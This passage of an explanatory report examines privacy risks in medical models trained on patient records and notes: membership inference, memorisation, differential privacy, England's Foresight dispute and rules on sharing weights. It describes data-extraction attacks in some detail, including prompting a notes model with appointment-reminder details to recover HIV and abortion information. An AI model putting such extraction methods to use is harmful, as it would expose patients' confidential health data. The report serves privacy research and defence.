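Repeated training raised the risk. In one model, the AUROC rose from 0.573 after the first pass through the data to 0.797 after the tenth. This matters for medical records because hospitals have limited data and tend to reuse it. For example, Fallahpour and colleagues trained the earlier EHRMamba for 15 passes.

However, a successful membership test does not mean that anyone can extract the record. Of the 1,000 texts that Hayes and colleagues' test most strongly identified as training data, 713 were training data. Even for the most vulnerable of these, someone would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the model to reproduce the next 50 tokens.

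Model size is another reason for caution. CLMBR-T-base has more than twice as many parameters as the model that Stibbe and colleagues tested, and newer record models are larger still. Hayes and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable when the amount of training data stayed the same, but not consistently when the data grew with the model. In a set of skin images, Knolle and colleagues found that no patients had an AUROC of 0.95 or more in their smallest model, but about one in ten did in their largest. They assumed that each image came from a different patient. A hospital that trains a larger model on the same patients should therefore not rely on an audit of the smaller one.

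Both audits of record models also used a single dataset from one American hospital. The auditors gave the models records and examined the generated codes, probabilities or embeddings, but did not test what someone could learn directly from the weights. Tonekaboni and colleagues argue in their 2026 follow-up that downloadable weights carry more risk than access through a controlled service, because anyone who has the weights can probe the model repeatedly and share it.

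Continued pre-training creates a risk that neither audit measured. A small hospital that adapts a shared model may train it repeatedly on a few thousand local patients, which is closer to how the overfit model was trained, on 1,000 patients, than to how the main model was. If the hospital then shares the adapted weights, an audit of the original model does not cover the local patients.

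## Language models trained on clinical notes and the release of their weights

Audits of models trained on coded records found only weak traces of individual patients. Language models trained on clinical notes have leaked far more patient information, largely because of what the notes contain and how staff write them.

A coded record can hold only entries from a fixed vocabulary. The model that Stibbe and colleagues audited had 4,509 possible tokens, none of them a name or phone number. A language model trained on clinical notes uses pieces of words as tokens, so it can spell out anything a doctor typed.

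Notes also contain phrases that occur only once. *Generation and evaluation of artificial mental health records for Natural Language Processing* gives the example "the accident was widely reported in the press". A reader who remembers the accident may know who the patient is, even though the phrase contains no name.

Doctors often copy text from a patient's last note into the next one, so some passages occur many times in clinical notes. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, point out that language models are more likely to memorise text that recurs, even with small changes. Their training data had an average of 14 notes per patient, so a sentence copied into every note for a typical patient could appear about 14 times in a single pass through the data.

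### An early attempt to recover names

In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) asked whether a hospital could safely release a model trained on notes that still contained patients' names. They used BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words and was then the usual choice for medical text. Their notes came from MIMIC-III, an older release of the Boston intensive-care data in which placeholders replace the names. They filled the placeholders with random invented names, continued training BERT on these notes, and then tried to recover information about the 27,906 patients named in them.

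Researchers gave BERT a sentence stating that a named patient had a condition, with the condition hidden, and ranked the possible diagnoses by how well each fit the gap. This ranking had an AUROC of 0.614. Ranking diagnoses by how common they were in the hospital, without using the model or the patient's name, scored 0.926.

Next they trained a small classifier on BERT's embeddings of a name together with a condition. It scored 0.917, but it scored 0.932 when they left out the name, so it had mostly learned which conditions are common. When they trained a separate classifier for each condition, the scores fell to about 0.5. Another classifier, trained to detect whether a name had appeared in the notes, scored 0.508.

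One reason for these failures is that BERT rarely saw a name near a diagnosis, since only 0.3% of the sentences contained the patient's last name. But the first test went no better (0.616) when the researchers put the name at the start of every sentence. BERT is also poorly suited to writing text, so it is hard to extract whole passages from it. The researchers generated text with it anyway and ranked names by how likely they were to be memorised. Of the top 100 names, 84 belonged to patients in the notes for the version with a name in every sentence, compared with 16 for the ordinary version.

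Lehman and colleagues advised researchers to release only models trained on de-identified notes. They did not conclude that release was safe, and warned that larger models and models that generate text one word at a time might memorise more.

### Larger models that write text

Li, Qian and colleagues tested models of that kind in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025), which *Nature Communications* published in June 2026. Most were versions of Llama, Meta's open language model, that other teams had trained further on medical text. Li and colleagues gave each model the first 50 tokens of a training document and let it continue. They counted the document as reproduced if the continuation contained at least 30 consecutive tokens of the original.

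| Model | Training text | Reproduced by the model | Reproduced by Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Me-LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | MIMIC-III notes | 15.32% | 0.10% |
| Meditron, 7 billion | Clinical guidelines | 10.48% | 1.23% |
| Meditron, 70 billion | Clinical guidelines | 21.78% | 1.23% |
| Meditron, 7 billion | Journal articles | 0.25% | 0.18% |

Reproducing a guideline accurately is useful, and much of the other reproduced text was harmless. Of the 800 reproduced passages the researchers read, 192 were the same website disclaimer. The figure for MIMIC-III is more worrying because the text comes from patients' notes, although some of it must be stock phrases that a model could learn without memorizing any one patient's notes.

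Li and colleagues also fine-tuned two models to suggest diagnoses, using the records of 10,000 emergency patients at Yale New Haven Health. They deliberately left the identifiers in. After fine-tuning, the first suggestion of the general-purpose model, Llama 3, was right 54.8% of the time, up from 48.6%.

The fine-tuned Llama 3 reproduced text from 2.3% of the training records when given the first 50 tokens, and from 28.2% when given 500. However, before fine-tuning, when it had not been trained on these records, the same model scored 7.2% on the 500-token test. Notes are repetitive and formulaic, so a long prompt can be enough to produce a match. At least a quarter of the 28.2% can therefore be explained without memorization. The true share may be higher, because fine-tuning also teaches a model Yale's usual phrasing. A comparison with Yale patients held out of training would distinguish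 memorization from learned phrasing, but Li and colleagues used the model before fine-tuning as their baseline.

The output for the 10,000 records contained 3,192 identifiers that matched the patient's real record: 2,212 dates and ages, 901 names and 79 places. The names could belong to clinicians as well as patients.

The researchers then read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the original notes. They found 30 identifiers that their detection software had missed and 98 other details they considered sensitive. Some of these were fairly mild. Of the missed identifiers, 23 were the patient's sex. Another 32 of the sensitive details only recorded who had given the medical history, such as a daughter, but 19 concerned a history of substance use.

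Stopping training early reduces memorisation but does not prevent it. The other fine-tuned model, Med-Llama-3, was already reproducing much more text by the third or fourth pass through the data, but its diagnoses kept improving until the seventh. By then it reproduced text from 7.5% of records. After ten passes it reproduced text from 11.6%, and its diagnoses had become worse.

Li and colleagues report that up to 87% of memorised content survives further fine-tuning, but they measured this on clinical guidelines, not patient notes. They compared Meditron before and after fine-tuning on medical exam questions. When prompted with 500 tokens, both versions could reproduce 87% of the passages that either one reproduced. The fine-tuned version still reproduced about 93% of the passages that the original reproduced. With 50-token prompts, the figure was 79%.

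This persistence is unsurprising because the researchers fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged. Full fine-tuning might erase more of the source hospital's text. A hospital that adapts a shared notes model with LoRA should assume that the model still contains that text.

### What an appointment reminder can reveal

Li and colleagues prompted their models with pieces of the original notes, which few outsiders would have. Ronaghi and colleagues instead studied what someone could learn from information that people plausibly have. They continued training Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model with 9 billion parameters, on 378,035 notes from 192 small American family practices. The notes still contained names, and each of the 26,948 patients had at least one sensitive diagnosis.

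The least informed attacker in the test knew only what an acquaintance might know, such as the patient's age, sex, occupation and number of children. For this attacker, the model reproduced almost none of the patient's notes, and its output revealed sensitive diagnoses no better than chance.

The next test used the patient's name and date of birth, the date of the last visit, the clinician's name and the location of the practice. Most of this would be on an appointment reminder. With these details, 95.9% of the generated notes contained passages copied from the patient's real notes, drawn from an average of 2.81 of them. The AUROC was 0.91 for whether the patient had had an abortion and 0.82 for HIV.

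Inference can hardly explain these scores; a name and a visit date are weak evidence of whether someone has HIV, and age and sex alone had given results no better than chance. The details probably work so well because each training note begins with them, and the model has learned what text follows each particular heading.

About 36% of the copied tokens were template text, such as section headings and lists of symptoms the patient did not have, but the rest could reveal something about patients. The result suggests that training on identifiable notes is risky. The risk would probably be much lower for a model trained on notes without names and birth dates.

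A model can also leak patient data without an attacker. Tonekaboni and colleagues imagine a hospital that buys a note-writing model whose vendor fine-tuned it on discharge summaries containing identifiers. In their scenario, a doctor starts typing a follow-up instruction and accepts the model's suggested ending, which puts another patient's name and a phone number into the chart.

### Released weights and query services

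A hospital can let others query its model while keeping the weights on its own computers. It can then limit and log each user's queries, remove names from the output, and hide the model's probabilities. If someone finds a leak, the hospital can shut the service down.

None of these controls applies once someone has downloaded the weights. They can query the model without limit and without anyone else knowing. They can also inspect the model's internal values as it processes a text, which a query service would not normally show. A licence or data agreement, which the next section covers, can forbid these uses but cannot physically prevent them.

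Releasing a model's weights is also permanent in practice. If a patient later asks a hospital to remove their data, the hospital can retrain the model without that patient's notes and replace the version it runs as a service. It cannot replace copies of the released weights on other people's computers, and it may not know where they all are.

Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu measured part of this difference in *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models* (2021). They trained three small language models on hospital notes and tried to tell which text had been in the training data, with and without access to the models' internal values. They defined leakage as

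leakage = (share of training texts flagged) − (share of other texts flagged).

If a test flags 50% of training texts and 43% of other texts, the leakage is 7 percentage points. The researchers' highest result for single pieces of text was roughly that, in GPT-2, using a test with access to the model's internal values. Tests with such access consistently did better than tests based on the model's errors alone. The comparison is a little uneven, because the tests with internal access also learned from examples that the researchers had labelled as training or non-training text.

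Leakage was higher when Jagannatha and colleagues combined all of a patient's notes, and tended to be higher for patients with rarer combinations of diseases. Leakage was lower in the smallest model and in models that fill in hidden words. A hospital that needs only embeddings of its notes may therefore be better off with a small BERT-type model than with one that generates text.

Query-only tests have found weak signals in a more recent model. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tested Llemr, which answers questions about coded patient histories from MIMIC-IV. The test distinguished training questions from others with an AUROC of 0.54, and rewording the questions made no difference. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the other questions, it caught only about 1.5% of the training questions. It also needed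 the model's probabilities, which a service could withhold.

No study seems to have compared query access with weight access for clinical models as large as those of Li or Ronaghi and colleagues. The 2021 results show that internal access helps, but not how much it would add for a model that already reproduces whole passages when prompted. For such a model, losing query limits and logs may matter more than the added internal access.

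### Removing identifiers and repeated text

The most common defence is to remove identifiers from the notes before training. American hospitals often follow the Safe Harbor rule, which lists 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most dates and record numbers. Software has to do most of the removal, and its accuracy depends on the notes. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a test in which a trained model found only 39% of the names in nursing notes from an unfamiliar source, while dictionary-based tools found 97%.

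A tool that removes 97% of names still leaves many in a large dataset. In Lehman and colleagues' data, 220,782 notes contained a patient's last name, so a tool that missed 3% of them would leave the name in about 6,600 notes.

Removing every listed identifier does not make a note anonymous. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) gives the example of a child with cancer, whom a reader might identify from the name of a specialist hospital, a rare diagnosis and a date of treatment. De-identification still helps a great deal because it removes the name and birth date someone would use to ask about a particular person.

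Developers can also remove repeated text, as Li and colleagues recommend. This should reduce memorisation of copied passages, but a search for exact duplicates will miss a copied paragraph in which a doctor changed one drug dose. Removing text that appears in many patients' notes would mostly remove harmless templates, whereas the copies that matter for privacy are those within one patient's notes. None of the clinical studies described here trained the same model with and without such copies, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

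### Differentially private training

*From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* stresses that de-identification changes the data and carries no formal guarantee. Differential privacy is a property of the training method, and it does carry one. Suppose D and D′ are two datasets that differ by one record, and M is the training procedure, which includes some randomness. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible trained models,

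P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. If we ignore δ, a model with ε = 1 can raise someone's estimate that a record was in the training data from 50% to at most 73%. With ε = 6 the limit is 99.8%, so the guarantee alone gives little assurance.

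The usual training method works as follows:

1. For each example, compute the change it would make to the weights.
2. Shrink any change that exceeds a fixed size, so that no example has too much influence.
3. Add up the changes in the batch, add random noise, and update the weights.

Differentially private training adds noise that hides the contribution of any one example, but the noise also hides part of what the model should learn. Large batches help because the useful changes add up while the amount of noise stays the same. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models (2026)* notes that the method therefore generally needs large datasets, which small hospitals don't have.

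The privacy guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. That study uses a whole document as the unit of privacy, while VaultGemma, a language model pre-trained with differential privacy, uses a sequence of 1,024 tokens. A patient usually has several notes, and a privacy budget of ε per note grows to kε for a patient with k notes. A budget of 0.5 per note therefore becomes 7 for a patient with 14 notes.

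*How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (Dufour and Duncan, 2025) measured how much differential privacy reduces accuracy, using 44,778 de-identified discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. The models predicted which of the 50 most common diagnosis codes applied to each summary. The table shows their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and equal 1 for a perfect model. Without differential privacy, the F1 score was 0.521.

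| Training method | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private training of the model itself | 0.258 | 0.279 | 0.304 |
| Learning from two larger, privately trained models | 0.217 | 0.289 | 0.330 |
| Training on artificial notes from a privately trained model | 0.220 | 0.228 | 0.222 |

The best private model lost more than a third of the F1 score, even with a loose privacy budget of 6. That budget appears to cover a single summary, so the total for a patient with three admissions would be 18.

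In return, the AUROC for membership inference fell from 0.565 to about 0.5 in all the private models. This average improvement is small compared with what was lost. The argument for accepting that loss is that the privacy guarantee covers every record, including those of the few patients whose higher risk an average can hide.

Bhattacharjee, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Diagnose Privately*, report that privacy reduced performance much less when classifying chest X-ray reports. With ε = 10, the F1 score was 0.89, compared with 0.90 for the same method without privacy and 0.96 for full fine-tuning. The task was easier because software had generated the labels from the same reports. Their formula for the noise also omits δ and the number of training steps, both of which affect the guarantee, so the true ε may be larger than 10.

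Both studies trained models for a single task. A hospital that wants to share a general model of its notes would have to apply differential privacy to pre-training, which may hurt performance more. When Jagannatha and colleagues continued BERT's training on notes with ε below 1, it became worse at filling in hidden words than it was before that training. It was still worse with ε at about 400, and improved only when they reduced the noise further. Even then, they measured leakage of only about 1%, and they consider the calculated budgets far too pessimistic. But they tested only particular attacks, and an ε in the hundreds gives a hospital no meaningful guarantee against a better one.

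## England's Foresight model and who may reuse what was trained on patient data

A hospital can protect its patients' privacy well and still lack permission to train a model on their records or to reuse that model for a new purpose. Questions about both kinds of permission arose in England in 2025 over Foresight, a model that researchers had trained on the records of about 57 million people.

### A national model with a COVID-19 permission

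*Foresight* (2022) describes an earlier model of the same name, trained on the clinical notes of 811,336 patients in three hospital datasets. The national version uses coded events. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, researchers at University College London and King's College London used more than 10 billion events of over 40,000 types, recorded between November 2018 and December 2023. This averages about 175 events per person. Like the Stanford model, Foresight learns by predicting the next event.

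The researchers trained Foresight in NHS England's Secure Data Environment, a platform where approved people can analyse records but cannot take them away. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing power, and NHS England says that neither had access to the records or the model.

Some of the records came from GPs, the family doctors who hold most people's lifelong medical history in England. The NHS began collecting these records centrally in 2020, for COVID-19 purposes only, according to *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint to the data protection regulator by the campaign group medConfidential. Foresight fitted that purpose, at least according to its official title, "Foresight: a generative artificial intelligence model of patient trajectories across the COVID-19 pandemic".

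The researchers' public statements were broader. When they announced the pilot on 7 May 2025, they suggested it could help reduce health inequalities and plan services (Maudsley BRC, 2025). Chris Tomlinson, one of the lead researchers, told The Independent that the team was predicting COVID-19 outcomes but also testing whether the model could predict hospitalisation, death and the onset of more than 1,000 conditions.

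These tests could count as COVID-19 research because the pandemic disrupted care for almost every disease. But by that reasoning, a COVID-only permission would exclude very little research.

### What the GPs objected to

Later that month, a joint IT committee of the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) wrote to NHS England to question whether the project was lawful. The committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and refer itself to the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

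Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* quotes David Wrigley of the BMA as saying that GPs had not known the COVID-19 data was being used to train Foresight. The RCGP's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, pointed out that GPs are legally responsible for their patients' records and wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data "beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025). Both organisations objected to the purpose for which the data was used and to not having been told, but neither claimed that Foresight had leaked anything.

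NHS England paused the project on 29 May 2025 while its data protection officer carried out a review. It defended the privacy controls but did not say in its statement to Pulse why GPs had not heard about the project.

Two written answers to Parliament explain how this happened. Foresight was one of dozens of projects under a single agreement between the NHS and a group of universities, led by the research institute Health Data Research UK. An independent advisory group reviewed that agreement on eight dates between June 2020 and November 2022, and a group representing the medical profession gave advice in June 2020 and July 2021. Individual projects needed approval only from the programme's own board, where an NHS representative had to agree (Merron, 2025, in *NHS: Databases*). Ten days later, the minister confirmed in *Medical Records* (2025) that the independent group did not review the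 projects individually.

According to medConfidential, Foresight began in 2023, so all of this outside advice came before it. The researchers could therefore say they had followed the agreed route, while the GPs could object that nobody had consulted them about training a national AI model. Foresight was a different kind of project from the urgent studies of heart disease and COVID-19 that the approval process was designed for.

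### Where the project stands in late 2026

Foresight is still paused. In August 2026 the researchers published a preprint, which medConfidential quotes at length in *The Adolescent Health Study*. Before the pause, the researchers had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full training dataset, and had started to measure how well it predicted direct and indirect COVID-19 outcomes. They had not yet asked to export the results, so nobody outside the secure environment can judge whether Foresight predicts well. This makes it hard to weigh the benefits against the objections.

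The ICO's report on Foresight does not seem to be public, so its conclusions are hard to establish. When someone requested the ICO's correspondence with NHS England about Foresight, the ICO withheld part of it (*IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025). According to medConfidential, a party to the dispute that is strongly critical of the researchers, the ICO found that NHS England was legally responsible for the data and accepted NHS England's view that Foresight was a COVID-19 project. But medConfidential says the ICO also found that the project had not followed NHS England's rules.

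Since the pause, NHS England has ended the old approval route and sent the programme's pending projects to its independent advisory group, which at first declined to support most of them. Foresight's team has not applied through the new route, according to medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026).

The government has also loosened the COVID-only rule. In November 2025 it announced a plan for a legal direction called "GP Data for Consented Research", according to MediFormatica, and medConfidential reports that a direction allowing wider reuse followed in 2026. Judging by its title, "GP Data for Consented Research" covers studies whose participants have consented, so it would not obviously help Foresight, whose 57 million patients were never asked individually.

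### Whether permission for the records covers the model

NHS England lists using Foresight outside COVID-19 research and testing it in other countries as long-term aims. Both go well beyond the original permission. It would be hard to restrict the model to COVID-19 by technical means because, according to the researchers' slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025), it can estimate the likelihood of any outcome in its vocabulary. A database manager can refuse a researcher access to the cancer records, but once a model has learned from those records, the only practical control is over who may run it and for what purpose.

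The best argument for letting a model be reused freely is that research findings always have been. Suppose a study of COVID-only records shows that a common blood test predicts kidney failure. Doctors may use that finding for any patient without asking the people in the study again. If a model's weights hold only general patterns, they are a very long list of such findings. Forbidding reuse would also mean training a new model for every new purpose, so more people would process the same sensitive records more often. Patients with rare diseases, whom smaller datasets often miss, have the most to gain from a national model.

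Data protection law partly supports this view. UK and EU law generally treat scientific research as compatible with the purpose for which the data were first collected, provided there are safeguards. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 restates this in new rules on reuse, and its main provisions took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Bevan Brittan (2026).

On the other side, a purpose limit that covers only the training data is easy to avoid. Anyone with permission for one narrow study could train a general model, delete the records and keep most of what made them useful. GPs handed over the data in an emergency on stated terms. If those terms don't matter in practice, GPs may refuse next time, and patients may tell their doctors less. The research provision doesn't remove the separate duty of medical confidentiality or the limits in the COVID-19 directions. It also covers only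 research, not ordinary healthcare such as planning hospital beds or choosing which patients to call in.

The second argument is stronger for a model like Foresight because it does not depend on any leak. The GPs' complaint would stand even with perfect evidence that the weights contain nothing about individuals. The permission plausibly covered training a model to predict COVID-19 outcomes, but using the same weights to predict dementia, or lending them to a hospital abroad, looks like a new purpose that needs a new decision. The comparison with findings works best for small models, because a risk score with ten coefficients is easy to publish, check and explain, unlike a model with millions of weights.

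### When weights are personal data in Europe

Leaks matter more for the legal status of the weights. If weights count as personal data, anyone in the EU who stores or runs them needs a legal basis under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and an additional one for health data. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous weights.

Regulators have disagreed about this. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models do not store personal data, because they hold only statistical relationships between fragments of words. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, rejected such a general rule in December 2024. In Opinion 28/2024, it decided that regulators must assess each model separately. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if both of these are very unlikely:

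- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set from the model itself;
- that someone could obtain such data through queries, whether deliberately or by accident.

The assessment must cover all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The Board expects developers to document their reasoning, including the attacks they tested and the results.

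The audits of coded-record models would support a claim that those models are anonymous, but would not prove it, because they did not measure the risk to each patient separately. The language model that copied passages from patients' notes when prompted with the details on an appointment reminder would clearly not count as anonymous.

The opinion also deals with models whose developers broke the law during training. If such a model still contains personal data, a hospital should suitably check whether the developer trained it lawfully before adopting it. A regulator may also order the developer to delete the model. If the model is anonymous, however, unlawful training should not affect its later use. This gives developers a reason to prevent memorisation, but it could also allow hospitals to use a model that should never have been trained. The Board left five subjects out of its analysis.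 The two that matter most for a case like Foresight are special categories of data, such as health records, and whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one.

Later decisions have made the answer depend more on who holds the data. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that coded data can be personal for one organisation but not for another that has no reasonable way to identify anyone. By the same logic, model weights might be personal data for the source hospital, which can compare the model's output with the original records, but anonymous for a hospital abroad. An open release is harder to defend on this basis because some users may know enough about a patient to make use of a leak. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing a similar rule into the GDPR.

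Opinion 28/2024 does not bind the UK, although the UK's definition of personal data has the same origin. The records used for Foresight were personal data under ICO guidance, since the NHS had only replaced names, dates of birth and similar details with a code. medConfidential gives the example of a woman who has given birth three times. The dates of the births are probably unique to her, and anyone who knows them could find the rest of her history. One government minister nevertheless called the data "anonymised". Whether Foresight's weights are personal data is unknown. According to DESIblitz, a British news site, the researchers had not tested whether the model had memorised sensitive details at the time of the announcement.

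### American rules and the European Health Data Space

American law concentrates on the records. Under the HIPAA privacy rule, a hospital can de-identify data by removing the 18 Safe Harbor identifiers, as long as it does not know of a way to identify patients from what remains. It can instead have an expert certify that the risk of identification is very small. The rule then places no limit on what the data is used for, so a company may train any model on it and sell the model, unless a contract forbids this.

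English and American rules would therefore treat Foresight's data differently. The English records kept the exact dates of medical events, so they would fail Safe Harbor. If the NHS had removed those dates and the other listed identifiers, American law would not have required the project to concern COVID-19.

The HIPAA test is also hard to apply to model weights. A weights file has no name or date columns to delete, yet a model trained on identifiable notes may be able to reproduce names and dates. An expert could certify a model after trying to extract patient data from it, but the government's guidance on expert certification dates from 2012 and was written for experts examining records.

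In 2022, another American agency, the Federal Trade Commission, accused WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, of using an app called Kurbo to collect children's health information without their parents' permission. The settlement required the company to delete the data and any algorithms derived from them. This requirement is close to the GPs' view that a limit on data should also apply to the model, though the commission imposed it as a penalty for unlawful collection and not as a general rule on reuse.

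The European Health Data Space, the EU's new system for health research, limits the purposes for which health records may be reused and requires approved users to work in a secure environment. The regulation came into force in March 2025, and most of its rules on reusing records for research will apply from March 2029. It permits reuse for training and testing algorithms, including AI systems. Users may download only non-personal data, and only after the body that granted them access has checked the request.

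These download rules do not mention trained models. Presumably a developer will be able to take weights out if the access body accepts that they are anonymous under the test in Opinion 28/2024. The regulation does not specify which attacks a model must withstand, so two countries could reach different decisions about the same weights. Staff who check exports are used to reviewing tables for cells with very few patients, and they will need different methods to check a hundred million weights.

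### Four ways to control reuse

Until the law is clearer, the source site's choice of how to share a model largely determines what others can do with it.

| Method | What the source site can prevent | Who is shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Open download | Almost nothing after release | Only those without the hardware to run it |
| Gated download under an agreement | Anonymous access, and some misuse through the threat of sanctions | People without the required training, and hospitals that want to use the model for care |
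| Secure environment | Copying of the weights, and any use it has not approved | Anyone without approval, including most hospitals abroad |
| Sharing designs only | Any transfer of weights | Hospitals with too few records to train their own model |

Stanford distributes CLMBR-T-base through a gated download, so it knows who has the weights and can take action if they break the terms, but it cannot see how they use the model. PhysioNet, the repository that distributes the MIMIC datasets, tells researchers to treat models trained on its restricted data as sensitive and to share them through PhysioNet under the same agreement as the data. But Bio_ClinicalBERT, a language model trained on MIMIC-III notes and released in 2019, is available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face without any agreement.

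Access rules can also be narrow enough to exclude hospitals that might benefit from a model. For example, EHR-FM's developers plan to require an approval that few hospitals outside Taiwan are likely to have.

A secure environment gives the most control. NHS England could pause Foresight in a day because the model was held in only one place. If the researchers had released the weights on 7 May, the GPs' objections three weeks later would have come too late to stop others from using the model. Luc Rocher, a privacy researcher at Oxford, told the Science Media Centre that such models should stay in secure environments under strict NHS control because rich medical data is very hard to anonymise.

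The drawback is that few people can test the model, and no patient elsewhere can benefit from it. Outside auditors would need NHS England's approval to check it for memorisation. To use the model, a hospital in another country would have to send its patients' records into the English environment, which would need separate permission.

medConfidential proposes that researchers test models inside the environment and export only what they learn, such as which patients respond best to a drug. This would work well for some research. It would not work for risk prediction, because a hospital has to run the model on each new patient. The NHS could instead offer the model as a query service, with limits on who may ask and about what, but that would still require a decision on the purposes it may serve.

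The last option is to share no weights at all. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic neural architecture search for clinical prediction from electronic health records*, describe a system called ATHENA that passes on only knowledge about model design. It works as follows:

1. Each of four source hospitals in Florida trains one large model on its own records and tests many smaller versions of it, which differ in width, number of layers and two other settings.
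2. The hospitals share a log of the results. An entry gives the hospital, the prediction task, the four settings, the model's size and its scores.
3. A new hospital pre-trains a large model on its own records. Language-model agents use the log to suggest promising designs, and the hospital tests each one on its own patients.

Each setting has four possible values, so there are at most 256 designs, and a log of how they performed reveals almost nothing about any patient. With the same computing budget, ATHENA significantly outperformed four other search methods in 9 of 12 tests. The tests covered six tasks at a fifth Florida site and in MIMIC-IV.

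However, Li, Xu and colleagues compared ATHENA only with other ways of searching for a design, not with a borrowed model. A hospital can see from the log that four layers worked better than eight, but the log contains no medical knowledge, so the hospital's model must learn all of that from the hospital's own records. In Toronto, a model pre-trained from scratch on 1% of the hospital's training patients did far worse than the frozen Stanford model. A better design might close some of that gap, but a hospital with that few patients would probably still do better with someone else's weights.

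## What a hospital should know and test before reusing a model

CLMBR-T-base, the Stanford model, is one of the most widely tested public models of coded records, yet published papers differ even on the size of its vocabulary. Wornow and colleagues, who released the model, report 65,536 codes, while Nicora and colleagues, who used it in Pavia, report 26,249 tokens.

The developers report 141 million weights, which fits a vocabulary of 65,536 entries much better than one of 26,249. A standard network with 12 layers and a width of 768 has about 85 million weights in its layers, plus 768 for each vocabulary entry. The total is 135 million with the larger vocabulary and 105 million with the smaller.

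Both figures could be right if 26,249 is the number of distinct codes and 65,536 is the number of tokens. The developers gave each laboratory test a separate token for each tenth of its results, so one test can take up ten tokens. About 4,400 such tests would explain the whole gap. This is a guess, and Nicora and colleagues call their 26,249 entries tokens, which is evidence against it. A hospital can settle the question by counting the entries in the vocabulary file that comes with the weights.

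The dates also differ. Wornow and colleagues describe a source database that runs from 1990 to February 2023, while Guo and colleagues say the pre-training records run from 2008 to 2022. A model trained on records from the 1990s learned partly from drugs and codes that hospitals no longer use.

Users of a model can also spread errors about it. About 626,000 of the 2.57 million patients in CLMBR-T-base's training data (24%) were 20 or younger. *Benchmarking Machine Learning Architectures for Antimicrobial Stewardship in Pediatric ICUs* (Raehse, Schlapbach and Chopard, 2026), which included the model in a study of antibiotic decisions for critically ill children, described it as pre-trained on adult records. The mistake is easy to make because the test dataset Stanford released with the model contains only adults. A children's hospital that believed this description might reject the model for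 the wrong reason.

### What the documentation should contain

The table lists the provenance facts that a target site needs, with what the developers and Guo and colleagues have published about CLMBR-T-base.

| Fact | Why it matters | CLMBR-T-base |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | The model may do worse on groups it rarely saw | 24% aged 20 or under; 3% recorded as Black; race unknown for 43% |
| Dates | Newer drugs and tests are missing | 1990–2023 or 2008–2022 |
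| Vocabulary | The software drops other codes | 65,536 codes or 26,249 tokens |
| Value bins and units | A result in the wrong unit gets the wrong token | Tenths of each test's results across the whole dataset |
| Text results | An unfamiliar wording may be lost | The 100 most representative wordings kept, the rest blanked |
| Timing rules | A misplaced event can give away the outcome | Billing codes moved to the end of the visit |
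| Permission | It limits what the hospital may do | Non-commercial agreement |
| Privacy tests | The hospital cannot run the best ones itself | De-identified data and manual checks of text; no audit of the weights |

The timing rules are the easiest to overlook. Suppose a patient develops sepsis on the fourth day in hospital and a coder adds the diagnosis after discharge. Some databases give that code the date of admission. If the hospital tests a model that predicts sepsis at midnight on the first day, the input will already include the diagnosis. The model will look excellent in the test but perform worse on live patients, whose stays haven't been coded yet.

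Wornow and colleagues moved the codes to prevent this. They also moved events stamped exactly midnight to 11:59 that night, presumably because a midnight stamp often means that nobody recorded the time. A target site should apply the same rules to its own data, but it is unclear which of them the developers applied before pre-training. The same list of preparation steps includes removing everyone aged 18 or under, which they evidently didn't do.

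### What developers usually report

CLMBR-T-base is better documented than most models. Wornow and colleagues' 2023 review covered 84 models, 50 trained on clinical or biomedical text and 34 on patients' records. Unlike the record models, almost all of the text models had public weights, but their developers had never tested about half of them on clinical text.

The record models were hard to compare because their developers chose different outcomes, and even outcomes with the same name were often defined differently. The reviewers also listed six claimed benefits of such models. Most record models had evidence of better accuracy, and a fair number had evidence of needing fewer labels. There was little evidence for the other four benefits, including cheaper deployment, even though saving money is a large part of a hospital's case for borrowing a model.

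The review is now more than three years old, and outside tests have become more common since, but the standard is still low. *Foundation models for cardiovascular diseases and medicine* (Ye, Bronstein and Abu Hashish, 2026) sorts heart-disease models into three tiers of evidence, and a model reaches the top tier with results from one outside site or population. CLMBR-T-base would easily qualify, but so might a model that had worked at one similar hospital in the same city.

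### Whether the law requires any of this

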